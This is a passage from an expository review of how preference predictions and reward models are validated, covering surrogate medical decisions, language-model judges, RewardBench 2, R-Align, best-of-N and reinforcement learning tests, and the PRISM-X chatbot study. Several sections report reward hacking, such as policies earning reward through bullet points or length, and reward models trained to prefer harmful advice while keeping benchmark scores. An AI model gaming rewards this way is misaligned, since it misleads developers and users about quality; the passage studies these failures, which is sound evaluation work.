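| Two students | 94% | 40% |
| A student and a language model | 89% | 50% |

On the rewritten problems, the language models still agreed with one another. Two language models agreed on separate qualities, such as clarity and tone, 92% of the time, and two students agreed 58% of the time, excluding cases where either judge called a tie. The researchers used only comparisons on which at least two language models had reached the same verdict, which explains some of the models' agreement.

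Itzhak and colleagues regard the results for rewritten problems as inconclusive, because there were so few of them and the answers were long and tiring to read. They also acknowledge that tiredness doesn't rule out a bias in the language models. The human check therefore failed on the result that most needed confirmation, the reversal for personalised questions. More students wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the beginner is a description the researchers wrote. Real beginners could say which answers they found clearer.

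### Relatives who decide for patients

Medicine provides the largest body of evidence on how well people can make choices for someone they know. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors usually ask a relative to choose as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgement. Because nobody can check the choice against what an unconscious patient wants, researchers describe scenarios, such as a coma with little chance of recovery, to patients who can still answer, and ask relatives to predict the answers.

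Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report the combined results of 16 studies that compared patients' treatment preferences with predictions by their surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The studies included 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of dementia scenarios, gives a similar median of 71%, though individual results ranged from 33% to 100%.

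Talking about the patient's wishes seems to improve surrogates' accuracy less than one might expect. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement overall, although one study of 50 pairs in the dementia review linked earlier discussion to greater accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a review of research on older couples, such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

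Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates with a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average, and the researchers had to decide how the rule should treat vague descriptions such as "unlikely". Even so, surrogates who knew the patients were no more accurate than a rule based on what most Americans want.

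This makes raw agreement a poor measure of whether an outsider knows someone. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs on stroke scenarios and found 76.5% agreement overall. In one scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates were right for 96% of patients. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that they would. Two unrelated groups with those proportions would agree in 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, of random pairings. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the surrogates closed:

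κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

Predicting that every patient would want the drug would have been right for 97.5% of them, a higher rate than the surrogates achieved. In the scenario with the lowest kappa (−0.02), surrogates did no better than chance on this measure. Such results may help explain why *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That description is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 68% on yes-or-no questions unless one accounts for what most patients want.

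Methods that might replace relatives should also be compared with a constant guess. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) trained models on data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models reached up to 70.6% accuracy and were more accurate than participants' partners. That comparison shows little if partners are themselves less accurate than a constant guess. If, say, 65% of people wanted resuscitation, predicting "yes" for everyone would be 65% accurate.

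Other researchers propose training a language model on a patient's own messages and posts. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the messages reveal what the patient wanted, doctors can read them directly, and if they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer based on what similar people want. This objection is strong when the patient has written about the specific decision, but weaker when the evidence consists of hundreds of slight hints, which a statistical method may combine better than a reader can. Researchers could settle this by testing whether the personal model predicts the choices of people who can still answer better than both a relative and a rule for the general population. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from real patients' responses, but synthetic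 patients can't replace real people in this comparison.

### When an outsider answers a different question

Some of the surrogates' errors may not be failed predictions. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgement combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that the surrogate should follow that decision. A surrogate who rejects the moral claim may say what they think is best instead of predicting the patient's decision.

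Many surrogates seem to consider what is best for the patient rather than what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences, and a review that found relatives were more accurate when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgement. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of 26 experienced surrogates said they would not use a tool that predicts the patient's wishes, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Surrogates' own wishes also affect their judgements. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some apparent misjudgements reflect differences in how people feel about risk.

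A daughter who says "operate" when asked about her father's surgery may mean that he would want the operation, that it would be good for him, or that she would want it herself. Only the first meaning can be used to test whether a method has inferred his preference. Testers should therefore ask what the patient would want, and can ask separately what the respondent thinks is best. If a respondent's two answers nearly always match, the respondent probably isn't separating the two questions.

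### Verdicts from crowds, experts and language models

Outsiders can judge which option is better without knowing the person, which is an advantage for some purposes. Search engine developers have relied on such judgements for decades, assuming that a document's relevance to a query doesn't depend on who is searching. Lu and colleagues note that even in search, crowd workers agreed with the official assessors on only 68% of documents when labelling them relevant or irrelevant.

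Experts are the better judges when the question has a factual answer. A cardiologist knows more than her patient about which operation has the higher survival rate. But *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* observes that often no treatment is medically superior, and the choice depends on how the patient weighs the risks. Doctors are often wrong about what their patients prefer, so a method that matches the cardiologist's judgement captures some medical knowledge but may still be wrong about the patient.

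Because experts and crowds are expensive, developers increasingly have language models give the verdicts, then check a sample against human annotators. The results of these checks can sound more reassuring than they are. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators made 96 comparisons and called 39 of them (41%) ties. A language-model judge agreed with the annotators in 41 of the other 57, or 72%, with a margin of error from 59% to 82%. The 72% therefore measures agreement only in cases where people saw a difference.

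Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual comparisons. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) combined the verdicts of three language-model judges and compared them with human verdicts on 100 pairs of answers from a larger and a smaller model. The larger model won 66% of the time according to the judges and 63% according to people, but the two picked the same answer for only 74% of the pairs. Random verdicts with the same win rates would agree on about 54%. The win rates were close because the judges' errors in each direction mostly cancelled out. Their combined verdicts are good enough for deciding which model wins overall, but not for labelling individual comparisons to train a reward model.

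### Why agreement with annotators isn't agreement with users

A judge that matches the annotators' majority choice on every pair could still be wrong about a large share of users. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users always prefer long answers and 40% always prefer short ones. A developer shows annotators pairs of answers that differ only in length and labels each pair with the majority's choice, which is always the long answer. A judge that matches all these labels would be wrong about the 40% of users who prefer short answers.

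A pooled model that always predicts the long answer scores 100% against these labels. A perfect personalised model predicts the long answer for 60 users in every 100 and the short one for the other 40, so it scores 60%. If the developer uses each user's own choices instead, the scores swap. A third model that identifies half of the users who like short answers, and predicts the long answer for everyone else, scores 80% on both tests.

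| Model | Score against majority labels | Score against users' own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 100% | 60% |
| Recognises half of those who like short answers | 80% | 80% |
| Perfect personalised | 60% | 100% |

For each extra user the model gets right, its score on the majority labels falls by as much as its score on the users' own choices rises. A developer who selected models by the majority-label score would reject each improvement in personalisation as an error.

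Hiring more annotators makes the labels more consistent but doesn't remove the disagreement among users. Suppose 60% of users prefer the long answer in each pair, and the developer draws annotators at random from the same population. With five annotators per pair, the majority will favour the long answer 68% of the time, and two such panels will agree on 57% of pairs. With 101 annotators, the majority will favour the long answer 98% of the time, and two panels will agree on 96% of pairs, which most researchers would consider excellent. A judge that always picks the long answer would agree with 98% of the larger panel's labels but with only 60% of users.

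Annotators may also agree because they have the same instructions. If those instructions are to reward detail, annotators may choose long answers nearly every time, regardless of what they or the users prefer. A language model given the same instructions will agree with them for the same reason.

Majority labels are still useful when a developer has to give everyone the same answer, since the long one would please the most users. The label should also record how users split, because a 60% majority and a 99% majority are different facts about them. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to predict the distribution of preferences instead of a single winner. But some of its data come from personas, such as a "Concision Champion" who penalises wordiness and an "Everyday User" whose preference counts four times. If the researchers chose the personas or weights badly, a judge can match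 that distribution perfectly and still be wrong about real users. Even with the correct distribution, a developer can learn that 40% of users want short answers but not which users they are.

### Judges with a profile of the user

One approach is to give the judge some information about each user. Tests of recommendation systems usually count a film as disliked if the user never rated it. To address this, Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, have a language model summarise each user's tastes from past ratings, then use the same model to judge the unrated films. One sample profile describes a user who enjoys a "diverse range" of films, complex stories and iconic characters, which would fit many people. A judge working from it could easily fall back on what is popular. A tester can check for this by hiding some films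 that the user did rate, including unpopular favourites, and seeing whether the profile improves the judge's predictions for those films.

Other researchers check language-model judges against people, but usually not against the users whose profiles the judges are given. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) had a language-model judge score answers using a user profile. They supported its scores by showing that human raters gave similar ones. If the human raters also worked from the profile, they would miss whatever the profile left out, just as the judge would.

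In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that language-model judges and human annotators can disagree even when both have the same information. They collected 550 conversations between 50 real users and chatbots, had language models extract facts about each user, and used those facts to personalise answers to new questions. Language-model judges widely rated the personalised answers as better than generic ones, but human annotators found them no better in 54.6% of 1,101 judgements. The models also marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant to a question than people did. Some of the extracted facts were wrong, such as the claim that someone "is learning French", which was based on one request for a translation.

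A developer relying on the language-model judges would have concluded that personalisation was working. The annotators' verdicts are a useful warning, but they came from recruits reading about strangers. The users themselves might have liked details that the annotators found irrelevant, or been annoyed by ones that the annotators liked. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the human ratings, the models' scores correlated only modestly with those ratings, perhaps partly because the annotators were inconsistent.

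The alternative is to let people judge for themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, under instructions that did not present more personalisation as better. The researchers kept 821 of the 972 judgements after removing incomplete pairs and careless responses. If these judgements were independent, they could be used to estimate, to within about 3.4 percentage points, how often a language-model judge agrees with the people it replaces. The true margin would be wider because each participant made several judgements, and someone who likes short answers will probably like them every time.

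## Testing a reward model by the system it trains

Developers usually want a reward model's scores in order to produce a better chatbot, so testing that chatbot, called downstream evaluation, is more direct than testing the reward model on fixed pairs of answers. The two tests can disagree because using the reward model changes which answers it has to score.

### Picking answers and training on them

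In best-of-N sampling, the user sees only the highest-scoring of N answers, so the reward model's mistakes matter only if they change which answer comes first. If it swaps the ninth and tenth of 16 answers, the user still sees the same answer.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model, called the policy, so a reward model's mistake about a common kind of answer can grow with each round of training. The policy also starts to write answers unfamiliar to the reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models tend to disagree about such answers, and that they disagree more as training adapts the policy to one of the reward models.

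Suppose a reward model orders 95 of 100 pairs correctly, and all five errors have the same cause: it gives its top score to a certain kind of long, wrong answer. If 1 in 40 of the language model's answers is of this kind, about 5 random pairs in 100 will contain one, which accounts for all the errors. But best-of-N returns a long, wrong answer whenever at least one of the N answers is of this kind. The probability is

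1 − (39/40)^N,

or 33% for 16 answers and 80% for 64. A user who took the first answer would get a long, wrong one only 2.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning could make nearly every answer long and wrong. Another reward model with 95% accuracy might make all its errors on pairs of poor answers and do almost no harm.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to build a benchmark that predicts downstream results, and was designed as a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 items, about 70% of them based on real users' prompts that had not appeared in earlier tests. In most items, the reward model must score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

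| Domain | Items | A correct answer | How the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the rule |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right result | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or helps as appropriate | A language model applied written criteria, then a manual check |
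| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Incorrect answers responded to an altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several equally good answers | The researchers wrote and checked the items |

Malik and colleagues chose correctness over people's preferences, which they considered too subjective. A high score is therefore evidence that a reward model recognises good work, but little evidence that it has learned what any particular person wants. The ties items are a partial exception, because they penalise a reward model for strongly favouring one correct answer over another, such as "red" over "green" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow.

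To test best-of-N, the researchers had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven other benchmarks, covering maths, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The researchers used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of answer made little difference. The correlation may be weaker for a developer whose model already answers most prompts well.

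For reinforcement learning, they trained the same policy with 17 different reward models. The policy scored 54.1 on average before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with the policy's lineage and training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
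| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from a different lineage | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, those with higher benchmark scores did not produce visibly better policies. The policies were all within 1.2 points of one another, and the best came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. The three reward models in the last row were built from the same original language model as the policy but had different later training. They had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers, yet the top scorer improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

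### Equal scores, opposite results

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before naming the better answer. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE-Preference. The RewardBench 2 figures look high because the researchers split each item into pairs, which raises the score from random guessing to 50%.

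Each reward model then trained the same policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, but with RRM-32B its average performance collapsed.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct verdicts with bad reasons. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model picks a sympathetic reply over a clinical one because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. The verdict counts as correct on a benchmark, but a policy trained on such verdicts can earn rewards by adding bullet points. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match a reference explanation. For Qwen3-14B, the range was 20% to 40%.

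Across the reward models used for training, verdict accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's final performance. A stricter score, which required both the verdict and the reason to be right, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The stricter score depends heavily on one language model, Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched. Gemini-3-Pro agreed well with human annotators, but on only 53 cases. The reasons a model writes may also differ from what determined its verdict.

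### Benchmarks for individual preferences

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to predict how well a reward model would serve individual users. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of points that user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. The best reward model preferred the first answer about 76% of the time in its best subject area.

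Most of these tests gave the reward models no information about the user, so the models' better-than-chance scores must come from points that many people would want covered, or from differences in general quality. Human raters scored the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, although Ma and colleagues consider the two answers in each pair equally good in general.

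Personalized RewardBench ranked six reward models by their accuracy on its benchmark and by the quality of the answers they led to in best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two older personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, at 0.09 for best-of-16 and 0.03 and 0.14 for reinforcement learning. The most accurate model on Personalized RewardBench also led to the best answers in both tests. But the least accurate model came second in both, and ranking six models at random would produce a correlation of 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time.

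Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that they measured each model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. That makes each accuracy figure precise, but the rankings still compare only six reward models. The reinforcement learning results were also erratic. With one reward model, the policy's score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.12 to 0.04 on the arts and from 0.14 to 0.02 on society. Repeated training runs would show whether such results come from the reward model or from unstable training.

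### How one reward model can decide a correlation

Readers can use the published scores from these three studies to recalculate each correlation with reinforcement learning results after leaving out one reward model.

| Benchmark | Reward models | Correlation | Model left out | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 17 | 0.72 | The worst of those with reversed labels | 0.21 |
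| HelpSteer3, verdicts only | 7 | 0.37 | RRM-32B | 0.81 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | 0.37 | The least accurate | 0.90 |

A benchmark can look useful because the sample includes one terrible reward model, or useless because it includes one surprising one. Missing RRM-32B's failure is still a flaw in a benchmark, because developers need to catch that kind of failure. But this sensitivity to a single model weakens any general claim that verdict accuracy hardly matters. Without RRM-32B, the correlations in the study by Lai and colleagues are 0.65 to 0.81 for verdicts alone and 0.81 to 0.92 for verdicts with matching reasons, so checking reasons still looks better, but by much less.

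*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) also found a weak link, in a larger experiment that trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A separate reward model served as the ground truth both for measuring accuracy and for judging the trained policies, so differing standards can't explain the weak correlation. The cause must lie at least partly in how training uses the scores.

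### Why accuracy misses what training needs

In the simplified setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, the strength with which training pushes an answer up or down is

P × (r − r̄),

where P is the answer's current probability, r is its score and r̄ is the policy's average score. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer 30% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and poor ones otherwise, and their true values are 0.8, 1 and 0. The average is 0.25. Training pushes the mediocre answer up with a strength of 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 and the excellent one with a strength of 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075. The mediocre answer gets 22 times the push, so the policy may settle on it for a long time.

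A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at 0 would be less accurate but would steer the policy towards the excellent answer sooner. Other errors make almost no difference, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy hardly ever writes. Shang and colleagues used these ideas to adjust the accuracy measure, ignoring errors in which the worse answers still scored below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better, but its correlations with those results also stayed below 0.4.

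The formula also implies that an accurate reward model can teach a policy very little. A reward model is accurate if it scores the better answer higher, even by a tiny margin. But if every answer gets nearly the same score, r − r̄ is close to zero and the policy barely changes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow when a reward model's scores vary too little across the policy's answers. Since this variation depends on which answers the policy writes, the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

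In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was highly accurate on a fixed test, but it gave nearly the same score to every answer within each of the eight groups the researchers examined. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied its scores more and trained the best policy.

### Who judges the trained system

After a training run, somebody still has to decide whether the resulting chatbot is better. When a task has a correct answer, as in maths, researchers can check the chatbot's answer against it. Most of the tasks that Malik and colleagues used are of this kind, so their 0.87 mainly shows that a benchmark about correct answers predicts how well a chatbot finds them.

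Elsewhere, researchers often use a language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can determine whether training seems to have worked. In the R-Align study, training raised the best policy's average score from 53.9 to 61.7. All of that gain came from three benchmarks of open-ended conversation, which a language model normally scores. On the five benchmarks with answers that a program can check, the policy scored slightly lower than before. Training may have made the policy better at conversation, or it may have taught it a style that language models score highly.

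One such shared preference is for longer answers. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained a policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and tested it on ArenaHard, where a language model compares answers. With the smallest reward model, the policy's score depended substantially on whether the researchers corrected for style, and its answers grew longer during training. With the largest, answer lengths stayed much more stable and the policy got its best corrected score. A developer who looked only at the uncorrected score could have mistaken longer answers for better ones.

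Ma and colleagues gave their language-model judge each user's list of points, and it agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But each pair contrasts an answer written to cover the points with one written to avoid them, so the two are much easier to tell apart than two attempts by a trained policy. The raters also worked from the lists, so they and the judge would have missed anything the lists left out. *PRMB* (2026), which tests reward models on counselling conversations, scores the selected replies by how closely their text matches a counsellor's reply, but a client might have found a quite different reply more helpful.

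When people compare the old and new chatbots, the developer must again choose a validation target. Users can pick the answer they prefer on the spot, but such choices can favour flattery. If annotators pick on users' behalf, the result is a third-party judgement. A developer who wants to know whether users will still approve a month later has to ask them then.

### When a benchmark is enough

Running a benchmark takes much less compute than training a policy. An average reward model with 8 billion parameters completes RewardBench 2 in about eight minutes. The resulting score is enough to reject bad candidates, since the reward models that scored 42 or less all trained clearly worse policies than the nine in the main group. It is also a reasonable basis for choosing a best-of-N selector, provided the tasks resemble the benchmark's and the language model's answers vary in quality.

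A reward model can score well on a benchmark and still have a fault that the benchmark barely covers. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained reward models on narrow sets of harmful advice until the models preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of held-out pairs from other subjects. Their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points and remained above that of another, unmodified reward model. After any further training, developers should therefore test the reward model separately on the kinds of answers that would do the most damage.

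Trying best-of-N with the developer's own language model is a useful intermediate step that requires no training. The developer can read the top-scoring answers to look for faults such as long, wrong answers, and can check whether the scores vary enough for the policy to learn from them. But it can't replace a training run, as the results for the three reward models from a different lineage show.

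Developers need a training run when they plan to use reinforcement learning and the leading candidate reward models have similar scores, or when a candidate comes from a different lineage or learned from different prompts. They also need one before claiming that a reward model improves a chatbot through training. Each candidate should train the same policy on the same prompts, preferably several times, and the judge should be independent of the reward models. The report should include the policy's final performance as well as its best. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate version of each policy, which is fair to a developer who can recognise when to stop training but can hide a later collapse.

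## The same method judged against several targets

Two recent studies each collected several kinds of evidence from a single group of people. In one, people preferred a new version of a method even though it predicted their choices no better than the original. In the other, several measures ranked four chatbots in the same order overall but often differed on which one a particular person liked best.

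### Letting people correct what a model infers

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a method that puts inferred preferences into words so that people can correct them. For each of 100 pairs of films, a language model lists reasons someone might choose one over the other. It then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity. The method scores each film on each dimension and fits a logistic choice model to a person's choices, with one weight per dimension. Without the dimensions, the choice model would need a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers that a neural network uses to represent a film.

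In the film study, 449 people answered the question "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" for 20 pairs. In a parallel study, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first only made choices. The second saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You aren't into action intensity", and could affirm or remove each one. The third could move each inference to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The method then pulled the fitted weights towards these corrections.

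In the first of three tests, the researchers held out one choice at a time, fitted the model to the other 19 and checked its prediction of the missing one. In the second, participants compared two summaries of their tastes, one from the model with their corrections and one from the same model without them. In the third, they rated the accuracy of one prediction from each version on a six-point scale.

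In the group that only made choices and gave no corrections, the named dimensions raised accuracy over ten random directions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. People also rated the named dimensions' predictions as more accurate. The table shows what the corrections added.

| Correction | Accuracy, tuned settings | Accuracy, settings participants saw | Preference for the summary | Preference for the prediction |
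|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 | +0.52 |
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 | +0.81 |

Accuracy is in percentage points, and the last two columns show average preferences on six-point scales, where zero means no preference. All the preferences were statistically significant. Affirming or removing inferences about dilemmas raised accuracy most but produced the weakest preferences on both scales. For films, the same kind of correction did not improve accuracy, but people clearly preferred the results.

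### Why people preferred summaries that predicted no better

The two accuracy columns differ in how strongly the corrections affect the weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned this strength for accuracy, using data from other participants. But the summaries and predictions that people judged came from settings that the researchers fixed before the experiment to give cautious previews. Comparing the −0.7 directly with the preferences is therefore misleading, because they come from different versions of the model.

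The puzzle remains even when accuracy is measured at the same settings participants saw. People preferred all four corrections at those settings, but only one significantly improved accuracy. The film study is also unlikely to have missed a large gain by chance. Judging by the reported effect size, the true change behind the −0.7 was probably between −2.1 and +0.7 points.

People may have recognised their own corrections. Someone who has just removed "You love action intensity" will probably prefer a summary that leaves it out, whether or not that statement describes her choices. If so, the summary test partly measures how well the method repeats a self-report. Choice blindness can't explain the result by itself, because people who accept whatever they see would favour neither summary.

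People may also remove an inference that is true but unwelcome. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked people about personal information a chatbot had inferred about them. Of the inferences that made them uncomfortable, 22 were inaccurate, and another 15 were accurate but concerned something they did not want brought up. A film-watcher embarrassed by her love of slapstick might remove that inference, and the resulting summary would please her but predict her choices less well.

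The summary and the choices may also describe different things. The summary describes a person's general taste, while the choices show what she would rather watch right now. Someone who loves serious drama may want a comedy after a long day, so a better summary of her taste may not predict what she chooses that evening.

The result also depends on how many choices the models learn from. The model with corrections was well ahead after only a few choices, and the two models converged as the number grew. A test after 20 choices could therefore miss a real benefit for a service that has little data on a new user.

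Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran the procedure on simulated people whose true weights they had set, and whose corrections were accurate about 90% of the time. Affirming or removing inferences raised accuracy by 3.7 points for dilemmas but only 1.2 for films. With 50 simulated people per condition, the 1.2-point gain could be chance. Since accurate corrections also did little for films at these settings, the lack of a gain from real people's corrections is only weak evidence that they misjudged their own tastes.

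The ratings of predictions are harder to explain. When two models predict opposite choices from a pair of films, exactly one is right, so if the models are equally accurate, each must be right in half of their disagreements. Yet people rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate, on pairs that the researchers had picked mainly because the models disagreed.

The way the researchers picked the pairs may be responsible. They prioritised pairs on which at least one model was confident, and if that was usually the corrected model, the selection favoured it. Participants also saw the predicted film highlighted before they chose, so they may have accepted a plausible suggestion. A stricter test would have them choose from the same pairs before seeing the predictions.

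### Four chatbots and several measures

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- a generic one, with no further training on PRISM;
- a pooled one, trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together;
- a personalised one, trained on the same ratings but with a small set of learned numbers for each user;
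- a prompted one, which received a written description of the user but no training on PRISM.

Participants compared four chatbots in each of four rounds, which covered a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote one opening message, saw all four answers and picked their favourite. They then continued all four conversations side by side for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the chatbots, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. The researchers also recorded which chatbot participants wrote to first after the opening answers and how much they wrote to each.

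The table compares the other three chatbots with the generic one. In the rows marked "odds", a value of 1.46 means that the odds of people picking that chatbot were 1.46 times the odds for the generic one.

| Measure | Personalised | Pooled | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening answer (odds) | 1.46 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| Ranked first after the conversation (odds) | 1.70 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Rating out of 100 | +5.78 | +4.33 | −3.61 |
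| Weekly payment | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | −$0.22 |
| Written to first (odds) | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Characters written by the user | +13.0 | +6.0 | +1.4 |

Every opinion measure produced the same ranking, with the personalised chatbot first and the prompted one last. People's behaviour differed much less between the chatbots. They wrote to the personalised chatbot first slightly more often than to the generic one, but neither of the others differed significantly from the generic one on this measure.

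Agreement was lower for individuals. The favourite based on ratings matched the favourite based on payments 72.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks among four chatbots. Opinions and behaviour agreed only about 30% to 39% of the time.

That doesn't mean people's behaviour revealed preferences they had failed to report. The researchers had told people to talk to every chatbot enough to form an opinion, and people sent each one only about three messages. One extra message could therefore decide which chatbot counted as the favourite, and people may send it to correct a bad answer. The 72.3% also overstates how much two independent measures would agree, because people rated and bid on the same conversations within minutes.

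The payments were also hypothetical. The instructions described a real purchase, and participants learned only at the end that they could not buy a subscription. Misunderstandings affected the bids too, since people bid about 50 cents less on average for each question about the price that they answered correctly in a comprehension check. Adjusting for this did not change the differences between the chatbots, so the bids are better evidence of which chatbot people liked than of what it was worth to them.

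### How much personalisation added

A developer deciding whether to train on each user's own data needs to compare the personalised chatbot with the pooled one, and the result depends on the measure. The personalised chatbot's ratings were 1.46 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference. Its lead in the rankings was not significant, and its leads in opening choices and payments narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

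Even the 1.46 depends on how the researchers handled technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, usually because no computer was free to generate one. A failure on the first answer lowered a chatbot's rating by about 56 points, and the pooled chatbot had the most failures. An appendix to the paper reports the ratings under six ways of handling these errors, so readers can calculate the gap between the two chatbots under each.

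| Treatment of failures | Personalised chatbot's lead over pooled |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 4.0 |
| Adjust for any failure | 2.9 |
| Adjust separately for first and later answers | 1.5 |
| Drop the failed conversations | 0.9 |
| Drop all four conversations if one failed | 0.7 |
| Drop everyone who had a failure | 0.4 |

The margin of error is about ±1.4 points, so the last three figures are consistent with no difference. They are probably the fairest comparisons of the chatbots' answers, because a shortage of computers is unrelated to what a user likes. But both trained chatbots kept a clear lead over the generic one however the researchers handled failures.

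People's sense of personalisation was a poor guide to which chatbot had information about them. They were more likely to rate the pooled chatbot's opening answer as the most personalised than the generic chatbot's, though neither had information about the individual user. They were less likely to choose the prompted chatbot's answer, which did use such information. In 79.4% of cases, the answer that felt most personalised was also the one they liked best, so a developer who asks users whether an answer feels personal may mainly learn whether they like it.

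The small gain doesn't show that personalisation is useless. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled chatbot may have adapted to users indirectly, because different people ask about different things, so their questions carry information about them. More data about each person might also help. The prompted chatbots used small models and simple instructions, so their poor results are weak evidence of what the best current systems could do with the same descriptions.

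### When a language model plays the user

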